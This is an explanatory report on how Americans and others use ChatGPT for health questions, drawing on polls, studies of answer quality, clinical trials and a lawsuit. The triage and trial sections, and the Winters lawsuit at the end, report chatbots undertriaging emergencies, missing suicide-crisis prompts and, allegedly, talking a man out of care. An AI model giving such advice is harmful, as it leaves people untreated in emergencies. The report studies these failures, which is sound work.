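The polls can't confirm OpenAI's figure, because the share of those people who are American is unknown. If the true total were 152 million, as in the earlier illustration of classifier errors, and 13% of them were in the United States, that would be 20 million Americans, or 7% of adults, which is also consistent with KFF's results. The polls count somewhat against the most extreme case in that illustration, a true total of 62 million. At the same 13%, only 8 million Americans would be asking ChatGPT each week, about 15% of the weekly users implied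 by KFF's results, which seems low for such a popular chatbot.

A poll about using ChatGPT for health in the past seven days could test OpenAI's figure better, but the comparison would still require an American count from OpenAI. If 13% of weekly health askers are American, about 200 million of the 230 million live in other countries, where none of these pollsters surveyed anyone.

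## Who asks, why, and what they do next

Most Americans who use AI for health say they want a quick answer. About one in five say a major reason was that they couldn't afford a doctor, and about as many say a major reason was that they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment. Both reasons are much more common among young and low-income users. Most users still see clinicians, but fewer than half of those who asked AI about mental health saw a professional about it afterwards.

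All of this comes from what people told pollsters about themselves. It may not apply outside the United States, for instance in countries where doctor visits are free or doctors are much scarcer.

The polls also cover other AI tools, although ChatGPT is probably the main one people use. *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*, from the market research company EMARKETER, cites EMARKETER's own January 2026 survey, in which 84% of people who use AI for health information used ChatGPT and 49% used Gemini. The 84% may be too high, because Gallup found that only 61% of recent users had used any general chatbot.

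### The reasons people give

In its March poll, KFF asked people who had used AI for health in the past year whether each of several reasons was major, minor or not a reason. Gallup asked people who had used it in the past 30 days to say yes or no to a longer list of reasons, which appears in West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026). The polls' wording differs, so the rows below match only roughly.

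| Reason | Major reason, according to KFF | Any reason, according to West Health |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted a quick answer | 65% | 71% |
| Wanted to look things up before seeing a provider | 41% | 59% |
| Preferred privacy, or felt embarrassed | 36% | 18% |
| Wanted help outside business hours | – | 42% |
| Did not want to pay for a visit | – | 27% |
| Could not afford a visit | 19% | 14% |
| Had no provider, or could not get to see one | 18% | 16% |
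| Had no time to make an appointment | – | 21% |
| Had felt dismissed by a provider | – | 21% |

KFF also found that 28% of users said a major reason was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with their doctor, which only happens to people who have one.

The shares citing cost and access are much larger if they include minor reasons. According to TechTarget, another 27% of the users KFF surveyed gave cost as a minor reason and another 26% gave the lack of a provider or appointment, bringing the totals to 46% and 44%. But the major reasons are a better test of whether people turn to AI because care is out of reach, since someone who mainly wants a quick answer may also be glad to avoid a bill.

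KFF doesn't say how many people gave both cost and access as major reasons. The share of users who gave at least one is between 19%, if everyone who gave one also gave the other, and 37%, if nobody gave both. That is a minority of users, but it amounts to between 6% and 12% of all adults, or roughly 16 to 31 million people.

Kikuchi and colleagues report that in Pew's June poll, 22% of adults use chatbots to get health information "at little to no cost", about two-thirds of the 34% who use them for health at all. This doesn't necessarily mean that cost matters far more, because Pew asked for a yes or no to each of eight reasons and didn't ask how much each one mattered or whether people could afford a doctor. Someone with good insurance and a doctor nearby may also use ChatGPT partly because it is free.

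The share of people affected by poor access could be higher than 18%. A chatbot seems especially quick to someone whose doctor has no appointments for three weeks, and that person might well choose "quick" without thinking of it as an access problem. The 42% who wanted help outside business hours may also have had trouble with access. Their answers support OpenAI's suggestion that closed clinics are one reason so many health conversations happen in the evening and at weekends. But wanting an answer at 10pm is a much milder problem than having no doctor, and it affects people with excellent insurance too.

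### Insurance, income and age

If people mostly used AI because they couldn't get care, those with the worst access to care would use it most. That pattern partly holds for insurance but doesn't seem to hold for income.

KFF found that 40% of uninsured adults had used AI for health in the past year, compared with 31% of insured adults, according to Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*. The difference comes mostly from mental health, for which 30% of uninsured and 14% of insured adults had used AI. KFF found no difference by insurance in the use of AI for physical health.

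KFF doesn't give the number of uninsured people in its sample. In Pew's October poll, uninsured people made up 9% of respondents. The same share of KFF's 1,343 respondents would be about 120 people, with a margin of error of around 11 percentage points. The overall gap of 9 points could then be chance, though the 16-point gap for mental health probably isn't.

Pew interviewed 445 uninsured adults, so its results are more reliable. Pasquini and colleagues found that 32% of uninsured adults get health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with 21% of insured adults. The uninsured remained more likely to use chatbots after the researchers accounted for age, income and other factors. Only 67% of the uninsured get information from health care providers at least sometimes, compared with 88% of the insured. Being uninsured probably leads some people to ask a chatbot instead of a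 provider. But if one adult in ten is uninsured, KFF's figures imply that only about one in eight people who use AI for health information are uninsured.

In Pew's June poll, 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 33% of middle-income adults and 28% of lower-income adults. Kikuchi and colleagues found a similar pattern in chatbot use generally. KFF's May poll showed a smaller difference, with about three in ten adults at each income level using AI for health at least monthly.

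Income matters much more to the reasons people give. Among Gallup's recent users, 32% of those earning less than $24,000 a year said they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. In KFF's March poll, 32% of users in households earning under $40,000 gave cost as a major reason, and 25% gave the lack of a provider or appointment. So for perhaps a third of poorer users, AI is partly a substitute for care they can't afford, while richer users ask at least as often, but for other reasons.

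The differences by age are larger still. Among users under 30, 38% told KFF that not having a regular provider or not being able to get an appointment was a major reason, compared with 6% of those 50 and over. For cost, the shares were 29% and 12%. KFF doesn't publish the number of users under 30, but it is probably only about a hundred, so the 38% could easily be off by 10 points in either direction. Even so, the 32-point gap is too big to be due to chance.

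Some of these young people have no regular doctor because they are rarely ill. KFF also points out that younger adults are more likely to be uninsured and to have low incomes, so the results for age, income and insurance partly describe the same people. Race and ethnicity overlap with these factors too. Black adults (21%) and Hispanic adults (19%) were more likely than White adults (12%) to have asked AI about mental health, but KFF found no such difference for physical health.

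Younger adults are more likely to use AI for health in all of these polls. Pew's June figures range from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those aged 65 and over. This pattern may be changing. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reports the biggest increases among people aged 45 and older.

People's attitudes toward AI predict whether they use it for health better than their income does. In Pew's June poll, 60% of adults who are more excited than concerned about AI use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who are more concerned. That 39-point gap is nearly twice the gap between upper- and lower-income adults. Using a chatbot may also make people more enthusiastic about AI, so enthusiasm is not necessarily the cause.

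### Whether people still see a doctor

In KFF's March poll, 80% of adults had sought health information or advice from a health professional in the past year, two and a half times as many as had used AI. In July, 22% of adults told YouGov that they turn to health professionals first, compared with 8% for AI.

The 80% covers all adults, including the two-thirds who don't use AI for health, so it doesn't show that AI users still see doctors. If all of the 20% who consulted no professional were AI users, they would make up more than 60% of AI users.

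In Pew's June survey, 22% of adults had used a chatbot to learn more about a diagnosis from a doctor or other provider, and 20% to understand lab results. Those are about 65% and 59% of the people who use chatbots for health. Someone asking about a provider's diagnosis must have received one, so most people who use chatbots for health have seen a clinician at some point, though perhaps not recently.

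KFF asked people whether they had followed up with a professional after consulting AI.

| | Asked AI about physical health | Asked AI about mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all adults | 29% | 16% |
| Users who later followed up with a professional | 58% | 42% |
| Users who did not | 42% | 58% |
| Users who did not, as a share of all adults | 12% | 9% |
| Margin of error for users | ±6 points | ±8 points |

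The two columns contain the same two numbers in reverse order, so they are easy to confuse. KFF's *Poll* (2026), the survey's press release, gives the shares who did not follow up, while the full results emphasise the shares who did.

Young adults are less likely to follow up. KFF reports that 21% of all adults under 30 asked AI about their physical health and did not see a doctor afterwards, and 16% asked about their mental health and did not follow up. In total, 36% of this age group had asked about physical health and 28% about mental health, so for each topic nearly six in ten of those who asked did not follow up. The share of young users who did not follow up on physical health is close to the share of users of all ages who did not follow up on mental health.

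Not following up doesn't mean that AI replaced a doctor. Many questions don't need one, such as how to stretch a stiff calf, and some people had already seen one. In Gallup's survey, 56% of recent users said they do their own research after an appointment. For mental health, KFF found that 11% of adults had used AI to get advice or coping skills and 9% to talk through personal concerns as they might with a companion. Some of them would never have booked an appointment. Others may have needed one but been unable to find or afford it, and the poll doesn't distinguish between these groups. KFF also describes mental health follow-up as being with "a mental health professional", so someone who discussed their depression with a family doctor might have answered no.

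Gallup's figure for skipped visits comes closer to measuring replacement. Of recent users, 14% said information from AI had led them not to see a provider they would otherwise have seen. West Health adds that 84% "still saw a healthcare provider", which is hard to believe literally, because it would mean that a larger share of AI users saw a provider in one month than KFF reports for all adults in a year. The 14% and 84% add up to 98%, so the 84% are probably the people who answered no, which would include anyone who had no visit in mind.

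The 14% is therefore the better figure to use, and it isn't small. It covers only 30 days, and different people may skip visits in different months, so the share over a year could be considerably higher. It also doesn't show whether skipping the visit did any harm, since a person might have had a cold or something that needed treatment.

AI may also prompt visits that would not otherwise have happened, but Gallup's figures don't show how many. In the same survey, 46% of recent users said AI had made them more confident in talking to a provider, 22% said it had helped them identify a health issue earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, although patients are not well placed to judge which tests were unnecessary. Raynes and Maese conclude that Americans use AI mainly to supplement their care. That fits the evidence for most users, but AI had recently replaced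 a visit for at least one in seven.

In the summary of its May poll, KFF writes that few "social media and AI users" take steps to validate what they read, and then reports that 36% follow up with a doctor at least most of the time. KFF asked that question only of people who use social media for health information, so the figure doesn't measure how often people check AI's answers.

### How much users trust the answers

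According to Pasquini and colleagues, 18% of people who get health information from chatbots say it is extremely or very accurate, compared with 65% of those who get it from health care providers. The figure is 48% for major health websites and 7% for social media.

Other polls seem to show far more trust in AI, or at least very different levels of it. Most of the variation comes from the answer options each poll offers.

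| Poll | Who answered | Positive | Middle | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues, October 2025 | Anyone who gets health information from chatbots | 18% extremely or very accurate | 58% somewhat accurate | 23% not too or not at all accurate |
| West Health, October–December 2025 | Users in the past 30 days | 33% trust it, including 4% strongly | 33% neither | 34% distrust it |
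| KFF, February–March 2026 | Past-year users, physical health | 69% a great deal or a fair amount of trust | No middle option | 31% not too much or none |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | Past-year users, mental health | 62% a great deal or a fair amount of trust | No middle option | 38% not too much or none |

KFF's respondents had to answer either positively or negatively. If Pew's "somewhat accurate" counts as positive, 76% of its respondents gave a positive answer, slightly more than KFF's 69%. A typical user seems to think the answers are fairly good but not dependable. The results for helpfulness are similar. In the full results of its June poll, Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 12% of chatbot health users find the information extremely helpful, 34% very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful.

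Ratings of doctors depend on the question too. In April 2025, 90% of Americans had confidence in their own primary care provider as a source of trustworthy health information, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Comparing that 90% with Pew's 18% would exaggerate the difference, because Pew's question had a much stricter standard. The right comparison for the 18% is Pew's own 65%. In KFF's May poll, 80% of adults were confident that they could tell true from false information from a doctor, compared with 56% for AI, though they may be wrong about their ability.

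The gap in trust between providers and AI is probably smaller for people with poor access to care. Among adults who get information from providers, 47% of the uninsured rate it as highly accurate, compared with 67% of the insured. NORC reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care.

People who haven't used AI for health trust it much less than those who have. In KFF's March poll, 18% of adults who hadn't used it for physical health trusted it on health. Pew's respondents in June, including people who never use chatbots, were especially doubtful about emotional support. Thirty-six percent said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, 17% said they do more to help, and 33% weren't sure.

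### Using a source without trusting it much

The 18% figure is low partly because most of the people it covers ask chatbots about health only sometimes or rarely. Among adults who get health information from chatbots often or extremely often, 45% rate it as highly accurate. Among those who do so sometimes or rarely, a group nearly five times as large, 13% give it that rating. People may ask more often because they trust the answers, or come to trust the answers because they ask often. The poll can't show which, because Pew interviewed each person only once.

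More than half of the frequent users don't consider the information highly accurate. Convenience is an obvious reason they keep asking. Overall, 48% of people who get health information from chatbots call it highly convenient, almost the same as the 49% for health care providers, but there is a large difference by age.

| Age | Providers highly convenient | Chatbots highly convenient | Providers highly accurate | Chatbots highly accurate |
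|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 35% | 52% | 63% | 21% |
| 30–49 | 43% | 49% | 62% | 16% |
| 50–64 | 53% | 49% | 66% | 16% |
| 65 and over | 66% | Too few users | 71% | Too few users |

People rated only the sources they use, so the two halves of the table don't cover exactly the same people. Adults under 30 are still three times as likely to rate doctors highly accurate as they are to rate chatbots that way. They differ from older adults mainly in how easy they find it to get information from a doctor. This fits KFF's finding that young users are the most likely to mention trouble getting an appointment.

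An answer can also be useful without being fully reliable. Suppose a man gets a blood test result on Friday, will see his doctor on Tuesday, and asks ChatGPT what a raised ferritin level means. If the answer is roughly right, he has a calmer weekend and better questions for the doctor. If it is wrong, the doctor can correct it. He can reasonably do this after every test, even if he rates the chatbot as only "somewhat accurate". The habit is riskier for someone with no upcoming appointment, because a wrong answer is less likely to be corrected.

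As with AI, people use social media for health information without fully trusting it. In Pew's October poll, 36% of adults got health information there at least sometimes, but almost nobody considered it highly accurate.

### Sharing medical records

Of the people who had used AI for health in the past year, 41% told KFF that they had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes. That is 13% of all adults. Among adults under 30, the share is 19%. KFF asked this several months before OpenAI released Health in ChatGPT widely, so most of these people were presumably giving ordinary chatbots individual documents. The survey result doesn't show how many would take the bigger step of connecting a whole medical record.

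The figure also leaves out people who type their health information without uploading anything. Someone who writes that she is 34 weeks pregnant with a blood pressure of 150 over 95 has revealed as much as many lab reports contain.

In the same poll, 77% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Among those who had uploaded such information, 65% were concerned, though only a quarter were very concerned. That means about 8% of all adults, or more than 20 million people, have shared medical information with an AI tool despite concerns about its privacy.

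Pew found a similar mixture in June. Among people who use chatbots for health, 29% said they would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable. Older people are more reluctant. AARP, an organisation for Americans aged 50 and over, found that 69% of that age group are not comfortable sharing such information with an AI health tool, most often because they trust their doctor more. Its survey of 1,031 people included many who don't use AI, which explains some of the difference from Pew's result.

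EMARKETER quotes a less reliable April survey by Tebra, which sells software to medical practices. Among people who use ChatGPT for health, 34% had never uploaded health information, 17% had uploaded blood test results and 11% had uploaded prescriptions. This implies that about two-thirds had uploaded something, well above KFF's 41%, though EMARKETER takes the results as a sign that consumers may not be ready to share their records. Tebra's respondents may have counted symptoms they typed into a chat as uploads, which would also explain why so few mentioned any particular document.

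## What is known about the answers people get

OpenAI's figure of 230 million is a count of the people who ask ChatGPT about health each week, so it doesn't show whether the answers help or harm them. Finding that out would require evidence on the quality of the answers and on what people do with them.

The evidence on the quality of these answers is mixed. In OpenAI's own tests, doctors preferred a recent model's written answers to those of other doctors. Outside researchers have found risky advice in a sizeable minority of real conversations. In a large British trial, people using chatbots made no better decisions than people using search engines and health websites. Much of the independent research covers models that OpenAI has since replaced.

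### Real conversations from four countries

Most safety tests of medical chatbots use invented patients. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella instead examined the donated ChatGPT histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which include 15,555 health conversations that 754 of the 1,252 donors had between December 2022 and February 2026.

The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to score ChatGPT's replies from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The score reflected how likely the advice was to cause harm, how serious the harm would be, and whether the reply included suitable warnings. Each conversation took the score of its worst reply, and the researchers classed scores of 3 or below as high-risk. About 22% of conversations were high-risk, from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. The median score was 6 ("very safe") in all four countries, and 4%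 to 6% of conversations got the lowest score.

One bad reply puts a whole conversation in the high-risk group, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of ChatGPT's health answers are risky. Long conversations are also more likely to be high-risk. If each reply had a 3% chance of a low score, a conversation with ten replies would have a 26% chance of being high-risk.

Gemini rated 40% to 48% of conversations about conditions and treatments as high-risk, and 33% to 40% of those about symptoms, compared with 8% to 12% of those seeking general information.

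One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in every one. In 61 of them, ChatGPT gave wrong or harmful advice or left out a necessary warning. In 56, it failed to refer the person to a professional or played down how serious the problem was. Some had both faults. This supports the high-risk ratings, but the researcher was looking for faults in conversations that Gemini had already flagged, and no panel of doctors independently rated those conversations.

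The scoring instructions also favour caution, listing "recommending professional consultation" as an example of advice with a negligible risk of harm. A chatbot that sent everyone to a doctor would therefore score well, although this would be poor advice for someone with a cold and little use to someone who lives a day's journey from a clinic.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had Gemini score some of the conversations again, this time with a profile of health details the user had revealed in earlier chats. Fasting, for example, may be harmless for a healthy adult but a serious risk for someone with an ulcer. With the profile, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country. In India it rose from 29% to 44%. The biggest rise was for fitness advice, which had looked fairly safe without the profile.

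These percentages cover only the 5,657 conversations whose users had an earlier history to draw on. Those conversations were riskier than average even before Gemini saw the profiles, so the 13 to 17 points can't be added to the overall 22%. Under the instructions for the second scoring, Gemini could also take off a point if the user was especially vulnerable, or add one if the user had strong resources. Taking off one point can turn a 4 into a high-risk 3, but it can't explain the whole change, because about one conversation in seven lost three points or more. ChatGPT may also have had no access to the earlier chats when it answered, in which case the second score measures its answer against what a better-informed assistant should have said.

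Many of the answers came from old models, but newer models mostly did no better. The high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, even after the researchers adjusted for the type of question. It fell back with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, but no country had more than 282 conversations with that model. Because of the worst-reply rule, longer conversations with newer models could account for some of the rise. The histories end before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, so the study can't show whether that model is safer.

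The donors were also a convenience sample, and those in India and Pakistan were mostly young men. Their results can't be generalized to the populations of the four countries, let alone to the 230 million people in OpenAI's figure.

### The test in which ChatGPT Health missed half of emergencies

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT Health's triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The researchers began testing two days after OpenAI announced the product, using 60 short cases written by doctors. They presented each case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a friend had said it was nothing serious, and collected 960 responses. In each response, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels, from monitoring the problem at home to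 going to the emergency department now. Advising less urgent care than the patient's condition requires is called undertriage, and advising more urgent care than it requires is called overtriage.

ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than was needed in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). Those responses covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The researchers wrote each case once with test results and once with only symptoms and history. They tested four textbook emergencies separately.

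| Emergency | Responses | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 16 | 13 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 16 | 5 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

If the textbook emergencies are included, the rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of how often ChatGPT misses real emergencies, because neither set of cases resembles the mix of emergencies people have. Sixteen versions of one asthma case are also much weaker evidence than sixteen different patients would be.

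The asthma failures are still worrying. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health correctly identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It also recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses to cases that people could have managed at home. Most of those 83 responses recommended an ordinary appointment, and none recommended the emergency department.

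Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT Health displayed its banner for a suicide crisis line. When a 27-year-old patient wrote that they had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case, but it appeared in none when the researchers added normal blood test results. Only four of 14 cases of suicidal thoughts triggered the banner.

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model, according to Pulse, a British magazine for doctors. ChatGPT Health ran on a version of the small model gpt-5-mini at the time.

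Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed criticism in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They point out that the test made the chatbot choose from lettered answers and did not let it ask questions, which a person at home could answer. They gave the original cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, varying the wording of the cases and the form of the answer. The table gives their results for the four asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

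| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

The free-text answers look worst in large part because each had to be converted into one of the four levels. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, see somebody that day, and go to the emergency department if they couldn't take the readings or the readings were high. The language models that graded the answers often recorded this as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", which counted as undertriage. About 60% of all the free-text answers similarly depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

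Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia, where they work. They also used only the basic version of each of the four cases, and ChatGPT Health had undertriaged one of the four in that version. In an earlier version of their paper, they blamed the format rather than the models' ability. They withdrew that stronger claim after finding that free text made the results slightly worse on the original cases.

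Their work is a good reason not to quote 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT misses emergencies. It is a weaker reason to discount the asthma result, because most of the six models' answers also recommended less than emergency care when the case gave only symptoms, whatever the format. Doctors disagree about that case. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay treatment, while the doctor who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues considered less urgent care appropriate. The objection about letters doesn't apply to the suicide banner, because ChatGPT displays the banner separately from the answer.

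A newer model did better on different cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, 7 of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 responses about breathing problems recommended less urgent care than needed. These included 4 of the 50 high-risk responses (8%), though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Because the cases differ from those in the January test, the two results don't measure how much ChatGPT improved in between. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, an earlier comparison of 16 ChatGPT models, found no overall improvement in newer ones. The best model chose the right level of care 78% of the time.

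Chatbots' measured accuracy can depend as much on the questions asked as on the chatbot used. HealthDay (2026) describes an audit of five chatbots, including ChatGPT, in which experts judged half of the answers problematic. The researchers had chosen subjects because they attract misinformation, such as vaccines and stem cells. Researchers at Penn State put chatbots' accuracy on everyday health questions at nearly 76%.

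### OpenAI's own results

In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's free users a new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, and in June it published an evaluation of the model's health answers. Doctors first wrote their own replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of doctors then compared these with replies from GPT-5.5 Instant and older models. OpenAI reports that, across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the doctors for accuracy, communication, completeness and the other qualities it considered. The panel also found that the model missed warning signs and failed to ask for necessary information less often than the doctors did.

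This is evidence that the model writes good answers, and doctors with unlimited time are a demanding comparison. But OpenAI ran the test and uses doctors' feedback to develop its models, so GPT-5.5 Instant had an advantage in producing the kind of answer such a panel likes. The 3,500 figure refers to responses, not questions. If each conversation had one reply from a doctor and four from different models, there would have been 700 conversations.

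The doctors were also limited to written replies, as ChatGPT was. A doctor in a clinic can listen to a patient's chest, notice that they look grey, and ring them the next day. The comparison therefore shows who writes the better reply, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT is better than an appointment.

OpenAI's other result comes from live use. An automated monitor looks for possible factual errors in ChatGPT's health responses, and the share with at least one flag fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI didn't publish the starting share. A 71% fall could be from 10% to 2.9%, or from 0.1% to 0.029%. With about a billion health replies a week, one for each user message, the first would leave 29 million flagged replies a week and the second 290,000.

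The measured 71% fall also depends on how well the monitor detects errors. If it caught half of all errors at both dates, the true error rate would also have fallen by 71%, but there would be twice as many errors as flags. If the new model's errors are harder to spot, the true improvement is smaller than 71%. A reply can also be dangerous without containing a false statement, for example if it accurately describes migraine to somebody who needs an ambulance.

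### Trials with people

Tests of chatbots' written answers don't involve the people who would read those answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three chatbots or any other source they liked. Each participant read one or two descriptions of a medical problem, imagined having it at home, and chose among five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions they thought might be the cause.

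People who used a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than the control group. Overall, 43% of choices were right. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

When the researchers gave the chatbots the full descriptions directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 95% of the time. That fell to about two-thirds to three-quarters in conversations with participants, often because participants left out important symptoms. Participants included a relevant condition in their own final answers less than 35% of the time. Many had seen the right suggestion but had not recognised it among the others.

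In one pair of conversations, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One chatbot reply advised lying down in a dark room, and the other correctly advised emergency care.

The trial took place between August and October 2024, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT's current models are significantly better at health questions and that the company has phased out the one in the study. The current models very likely are better, but it is less clear that people now benefit more from using them, since the models in the trial already did well on their own. A newer model could help by asking users more questions, which OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant does.

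The control group was also a strong comparison, because most of its members used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the one run by Britain's National Health Service. Matching a good national health website is a reasonable result for a chatbot, and people in many countries have nothing equivalent in their own language.

In a later trial, reported in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues randomly offered real patients at a large public hospital in China a chatbot to consult before their appointments. The experiment lasted a month and covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, but treatment still changed across the group as a whole. The share of visits ending in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share including a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. If the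 changes came entirely from the patients who used the chatbot, prescriptions fell by 27 points among them and tests rose by 16.

The chatbot's advice leaned in the same direction. It attached a warning to nearly nine in ten mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of lawsuits, which a drug recommendation that goes wrong could lead to but an unnecessary test probably wouldn't.

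There was no sign of worse health in the short term. Patients offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, though this could be chance, or they could have gone elsewhere. In surveys, they were less satisfied with their visits and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Whether they were better or worse off overall depends on how many of the prescriptions they didn't get were needed. According to the paper, doctors in China prescribe antibiotics too readily, so some of the reduction in prescriptions was probably welcome.

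These patients all had an appointment, so a doctor could correct a bad answer. The same is true in smaller or narrower studies of people using chatbots to prepare for a visit. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes a study of 98 patients in Boston, where the chatbot's suggestions included the confirmed diagnosis more than half the time. Doctors watched those conversations as they happened. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared three chatbots in Google's health app, in a trial offered to 5,960 American adults. People felt better prepared after using the two designed for visit preparation than after using a plain one. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether any of the chatbots was better than a list of questions on paper.

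### What a small error rate means at this scale

The two rates in the following example are invented. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's health replies contained a mistake that could hurt someone who acted on it, a billion replies a week would include a million such mistakes. If one in 50 of the people who received them acted on the mistake and came to harm, 20,000 people would be harmed each week, or about a million a year. The weekly figure would be fewer than one in 10,000 of the 230 million people who ask each week, so the same assumptions could support an alarming headline or a reassuring one.

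A count of ChatGPT's mistakes wouldn't show whether it makes people's health worse, because without it they would have done something else, such as searching the web, asking a relative or waiting. For example, if ChatGPT's answers harm 20,000 people a week and the alternatives would have harmed 30,000, it prevents 10,000 cases of harm. If the alternatives would have harmed 5,000, it adds 15,000. A full comparison would also include the people who went to hospital in time because of a good answer.

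The right comparison for a chatbot's answers differs from person to person. For someone who wonders about a rash at 11pm, it is probably a web search, and the British trial is the best evidence on that, though it is old. For the 14% of recent users who told Gallup that AI had led them to skip a visit, the comparison is with seeing a doctor. The Chinese trial can't show what happens when people skip the visit, because all its patients were about to see a doctor. Neither trial covers people who ask a chatbot because they can't get a doctor at all.

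### The Winters lawsuit

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that ChatGPT talked him out of getting care he needed. He sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026). In his complaint, he says ChatGPT described his dizziness and changes in blood pressure as "not something dangerous" and told him to stay in his recliner. He says he put off treatment for about six weeks, then nearly died in July 2025 of a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

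These are allegations, and even if a court accepts every detail, a single case can't show how often such things happen. Much of the case is likely to depend on what Winters would have done without ChatGPT. He used GPT-4o, one of the three models in the British trial, and collapsed about six months before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. He is nevertheless asking the court to award damages, order stronger safeguards for health questions, and halt Health in ChatGPT until independent auditors have confirmed that it is safe. OpenAI released the product across the United States the day after he filed, with a warning that ChatGPT can still get medical questions wrong.
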